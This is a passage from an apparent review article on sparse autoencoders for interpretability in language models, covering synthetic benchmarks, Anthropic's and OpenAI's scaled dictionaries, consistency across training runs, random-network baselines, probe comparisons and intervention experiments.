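The matching pursuit autoencoder had poor MCC and F1 scores, even though it accounts for overlaps between elements better than a single pass does. The researchers also varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which made the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other autoencoders reconstructed the data less well, while matching pursuit reconstructed it better but had lower MCC and F1 scores. The researchers conclude that it used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error without learning the features themselves.

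The benchmark shows that a more powerful encoder can make recovery worse, but it doesn't refute O'Neill and colleagues' results. Their sparse coding method had an L1 penalty and as many dictionary elements as features. Matching pursuit has no penalty on the coefficients, and in this benchmark most features had no element of their own, so after a few steps much of the residual came from features the dictionary couldn't represent.

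The ranking of the autoencoders stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. But when feature strengths varied widely, autoencoders with an ordinary L1 penalty had the highest MCC. Conjecture's team used that penalty in its 2022 experiment, where feature strengths varied from 0 to 1, so its method may have suited its data unusually well.

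### Is the small dictionary a fair test?

A dictionary with 4,096 elements can still get a perfect score, even though it can't represent all 16,384 features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an artificial autoencoder from the first 4,096 true features and their exact activations, and it scored 1.0 on both MCC and F1.

The dictionary's small size affects which elements minimise the loss. The 4,096 most common features all belong to the trees, and more than 6,000 of the missing features are more specific versions of them. These conditions allow hedging, where a mixed element reconstructs the data better than a pure one. Even an autoencoder that minimised its loss perfectly would probably score below 1.0.

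Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that autoencoders for language models always have fewer elements than there are features, though the number of features is unknown, so recovering features cleanly despite this is "not a confound but the target problem". This is a good reason to test with small dictionaries when choosing an autoencoder for language models. But it doesn't show whether Conjecture's success depended on independent features, because the benchmark introduced a hierarchy and a small dictionary together. The researchers varied many properties of the data but not the size of the dictionary. Training a dictionary with 16,384 elements would help separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of dictionary size.

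*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a dictionary with as many elements as there are features can still fail to recover them. The test data had 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active. The autoencoders had 3,200 elements and the correct number of active ones. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

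These conditions are much harsher than Conjecture's. The compressed sensing estimate of the number of dimensions needed, k log(m/k) without its constant factor, is about 102 for this data, which has only 100. The estimate is 23 for Conjecture's data, which had 256 dimensions, and about 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. Finding the exact coefficients may therefore have been impossible in the harshest test, even with the true dictionary. Finding the dictionary itself was still possible, since the fourth type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, recovered nearly all the features in one of the two versions of the data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) likewise presents its negative result as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and in practice.

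## What happened when the method was scaled up on language models?

In the autumn of 2023, two teams got much clearer results from sparse autoencoders on language models than Conjecture had in 2022. One team, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, studied small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Lee Sharkey, first author of Conjecture's report, supervised their work. The other team, Bricken and colleagues, worked at Anthropic.

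### What the 2023 papers took from the pilots

Cunningham and colleagues say their work builds on Conjecture's, and they cite Conjecture's toy experiment as evidence that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty can recover true features. They also compare their approach with the 2021 study of BERT.

Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several options. They also say the 2021 dictionary had fewer elements than dimensions, which is consistent with the 532 transformer factors on the study's website. If they are right, the dictionary was too small to separate features in superposition.

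In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey guessed that the report had saved research on superposition "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress". A small figure is plausible because Tristan Hume had said in December 2022 that Anthropic was already training autoencoders on activations.

By then Anthropic had also given up on models without superposition, the alternative Conjecture had found increasingly attractive. Bricken and colleagues trained models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, and single neurons still responded to unrelated things. To see why, suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time,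 for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it even without superposition.

The team also tried classical dictionary learning, but preferred autoencoders partly because they can handle very large datasets. The researchers also worried that an iterative method might be "too strong" and find features in the activations that the network can't access. An encoder resembles an MLP layer, so its abilities should be closer to the network's. On this view, some of the amortisation gap is harmless, because the network can't do perfect sparse inference either.

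### More data and clearer elements

| | Model | Dimensions | Activation vectors | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | Six-layer transformer | 1,024 | About 15 million | Up to 102,400 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | 512 and 1,024 | About 7 million in the main intervention experiment | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison of readability |
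| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 | 8 billion | 512 to 131,072 |

Anthropic's largest dictionary was only slightly larger than Conjecture's, but the team used more than 500 times as much data. This came to about 61,000 activation vectors per dictionary element, compared with 146 in 2022. The researchers found that more data made the elements subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret. This supports Sharkey's suspicion that the 2022 autoencoders were undertrained, although Anthropic's transformer also had one layer instead of six, and the researchers regularly reset dead elements during training to match vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

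Cunningham and colleagues' central result was that, in the early layers, dictionary elements scored much higher for readability on average than individual dimensions, random directions, principal components or independent components. The BERT study lacked this kind of comparison. To score an element, they had GPT-4 read samples of text on which the element was active and write a description of it. A language model then used the description to predict the element's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

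The advantage shrank in later layers. At layer 4, independent components did about as well, and in the final layer the dictionary was barely better than the alternatives. The method may work less well there, but the researchers point out that elements in late layers are often best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown. Quality varied even in the early layers, with the first five elements at layer 1 scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

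Bricken and colleagues studied a few elements in more detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the element is active. That share is 25% when the element is barely active and 98% when its coefficient is above 5. The BERT study examined only the strongest contexts, so it couldn't have detected this difference. No single neuron was equivalent to the element. The neuron whose activity correlated most with the element's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers chose these elements because they were easy to test, so these examples show what the method can find but not how good a typical element is.

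### How many features?

Conjecture had hoped to find the right dictionary size. Anthropic had earlier proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the simplest total description of the activations, but this didn't work on the one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues found that dictionaries with hundreds of active elements per vector could score better on this measure than sparser ones, and that the score was generally not related to how interpretable the elements were.

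As the dictionary grew, its elements divided, which the researchers called feature splitting. With 512 elements, one was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. If features keep splitting, there may be no single correct number of elements. The researchers suggest that a small dictionary could then serve as a summary of a larger one.

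Splitting could also be an artefact of the sparsity penalty, which rewards an element for "red triangle" even when "red" and "triangle" are separate features. When the researchers found hundreds of elements for the word "the" in different kinds of text, they thought the penalty might be partly responsible, but they also thought the network probably does represent some of these combinations. A separate feature for "the" in physics can predict the next word more precisely than the sum of a feature for "the" and one for physics.

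Neel Nanda's replication, which Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, is relevant to Conjecture's claim of more than 100,000 features. Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer transformer and found no dead elements, but more than half of the elements were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare elements had almost the same encoder direction, and 95% of them were active together on one input. Counting every element that wasn't dead would therefore have greatly overestimated the number of distinct features.

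### Did it cost more than training the model?

Conjecture feared that extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training the model, as did Bricken and colleagues. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with a dictionary 100 times as large would have about 20 billion parameters.

In 2024 researchers trained dictionaries on two of the leading models of the time. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe a dictionary with 16 million elements that OpenAI trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from one layer of GPT-4. They report that Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million elements, of which only 12 million were alive. In OpenAI's experiments, up to 90% of elements died without countermeasures. When the researchers gave the encoder a better starting point and added an extra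 loss to train dead elements, only 7% of their largest dictionary was dead.

Training such dictionaries was therefore affordable for a large company, but the GPT-4 dictionary was far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, but the score is that high only because zeroing the activations is so destructive.

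The cost depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be. For GPT-4, the researchers fitted the formula

error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute for training the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute for pretraining GPT-4. An error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average activation vector. The formula gives an error of about 0.24 when C is one hundred-thousandth, and about 0.15 when C is 1. If it held that far, which nobody has checked, an autoencoder that cost as much as GPT-4 would still leave 15% of the variance unexplained. Conjecture's fear was thus too pessimistic about getting a useful dictionary and possibly right about getting a complete one.

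The constant 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Gao and colleagues suggest that this error could come from unstructured noise in the activations, which Conjecture also gave as one explanation for its own confusing results. They add that many of the elements' activations, especially in GPT-4, were still not specific enough to one concept.

### Do separate runs find the same elements?

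Conjecture had treated agreement between dictionaries as a sign that they had recovered the underlying features, and Anthropic's first results on this test were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different random starting points and a dictionary on each. They then matched each element of one dictionary to the element of the other that was active on the most similar tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

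Paulo and Belrose (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the elements one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The autoencoders shared 42% of their elements for dictionaries of about 33,000 elements trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 elements trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

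Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched elements only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the elements in a typical dictionary still had no match in the other eight. These elements were less interpretable on average, but some were very clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another dictionary did something different. A single run therefore misses features that a person would recognise, which is a serious problem if the aim is the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

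The paper *Position* replies that the right design can make dictionaries much more consistent. Its main evidence from language models is an average similarity of 0.80 between paired elements from separate runs of TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. This result conflicts less with the 30% than it appears to, because an average and a percentage above a threshold measure different things. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

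The two papers disagree about which design is more consistent. *Position* attributes the low overlap to standard autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK, and found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more. The case for TopK in *Position* comes partly from synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where three features were active at a time. TopK autoencoders recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, and standard ones with 0.63. But the researchers gave TopK the correct number of active elements, which nobody knows for a language model. The synthetic coefficients could apparently also be negative, which may have disadvantaged the standard autoencoder because a ReLU can't output negative numbers.

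*Position* also gives a theorem on when two dictionaries must agree, but the theorem requires the data to include a particular set of sparse vectors. For 16 elements with three active, that set has 940,800 vectors. The experiment used 50,000, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the good result.

Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The first finding fits the undertraining explanation for Conjecture's low agreement, but the second suggests that more training might not have been enough. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove recovery, since absorption could recur in every run. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour also "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", so dictionaries that behave similarly may have different elements.

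### Readable elements in untrained networks

People may be able to describe a dictionary element even if the network has not learned the corresponding concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They compared trained Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with several randomised versions of each.

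Readability was scored by a language model, which was given an element's description and passages with some tokens marked, and had to decide whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the element was active. In many settings, the scores for random and trained transformers were similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

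As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that a word such as "left" had no consistent representation. Scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random transformers score highly because they still give the same token the same starting vector every time, which lets an autoencoder find an easily described element that is active on "left".

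The researchers consider two more general explanations. Text may already consist of many sparse features in superposition, which a random network passes on largely intact. Alternatively, the network may make its inputs sparser, or even create sparse structure that wasn't there. They use small artificial examples to show that both explanations are plausible, but don't decide between them.

Heap and colleagues' results also partly support autoencoders. In random transformers, each element tended to be active on one token or a few. In trained transformers, the elements became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if the network were building more abstract features. The autoencoders therefore did find an effect of training that the readability score didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure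 in trained transformers than in random ones. They recommend that researchers routinely include random networks as a baseline. For the BERT study, such a baseline would matter more for factors tied to a single word than for the one that recognises unit conversions.

### Comparison with simple probes

The BERT study didn't compare its factor for the verb "left" with a classifier trained on the whole activation vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison on many datasets. The researchers chose conditions where a dictionary of readable concepts might help, such as having few labelled examples or some wrong labels. Classifiers that used dictionary elements did best on some datasets, but adding them to the other available methods gave no consistent improvement.

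This is partly expected, because an autoencoder computes its coefficients from the activation vector. The coefficients can't contain information that the vector lacks, and they lose whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A dictionary can therefore help a classifier only by making the information easier to learn from limited data.

Gao and colleagues had reported a more favourable result on 61 classification tasks. They picked the dictionary element that best predicted the label for each task, and these elements did better than the best single entries of the residual stream. But single entries are a weak baseline compared with a probe on the whole vector, which can use any direction.

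Defenders answer that a dictionary is the wrong tool for classification with known labels. Peng and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), make this point in their title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Bricken and colleagues, for example, at first saw no rule for when one of Anthropic's three base64 elements was active, then noticed that it responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Nobody would have trained a probe for this distinction without first suspecting that the model made it. Once the distinction is known, though, a probe may detect it better.

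In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in assumptions, goals and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how well the method works.

### Do the elements affect what the model does?

Bricken and colleagues ran the removal test that the BERT study had left out. When they set the Arabic element's coefficient to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the element at its highest observed value, the continuations changed as expected from the element's description. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so the match between an element's description and its effect is an independent check.

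Cunningham and colleagues tested groups of elements on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They wanted to change the activations so that the model would answer as if the sentence had mentioned Vanessa instead of Bob. They ran the model on both versions and computed the dictionary coefficients for each. At a chosen layer, they then edited the vectors for the original sentence:

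x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here fⱼ is a dictionary element, cⱼ is its coefficient in the original sentence, and c̄ⱼ is its coefficient in the sentence about Vanessa. The sum includes only the elements that the researchers edited. In Pythia-410M, they needed fewer and smaller edits with dictionary elements than with principal components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the sentence about Vanessa. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so sparsity seems to have been important. The sparser dictionaries also reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how close the edited predictions could get.

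Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used the same kind of sentence to compare autoencoders on GPT-2 Small with a stronger baseline, a dictionary built from labelled examples. Its vector for "the recipient is John", for instance, was the average activation over sentences in which John is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. Some autoencoders, trained without labels, could edit names and positions about as effectively as this supervised dictionary. This is some of the best evidence that dictionary elements can control a model's behaviour. However, these autoencoders had been trained on sentences from the task itself, and a dictionary for general text has many other things to represent.

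Individual elements also have fairly narrow effects. Gao and colleagues estimated that removing one dictionary element from GPT-2 Small changed 10% to 14% of the possible next-token predictions, while removing a single entry of the residual stream changed about 60%.

An intervention can show that a direction affects the output, but not that the network uses that direction as a single unit. If a dictionary element lies halfway between two true features, adding it will activate both, and the output will change in a way that fits a description of the pair. In his later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey suspected that autoencoders don't find the features most relevant to how a network functions. He wrote that they search for directions that can be separated in the activations, and that the resulting features are probably too fine-grained.
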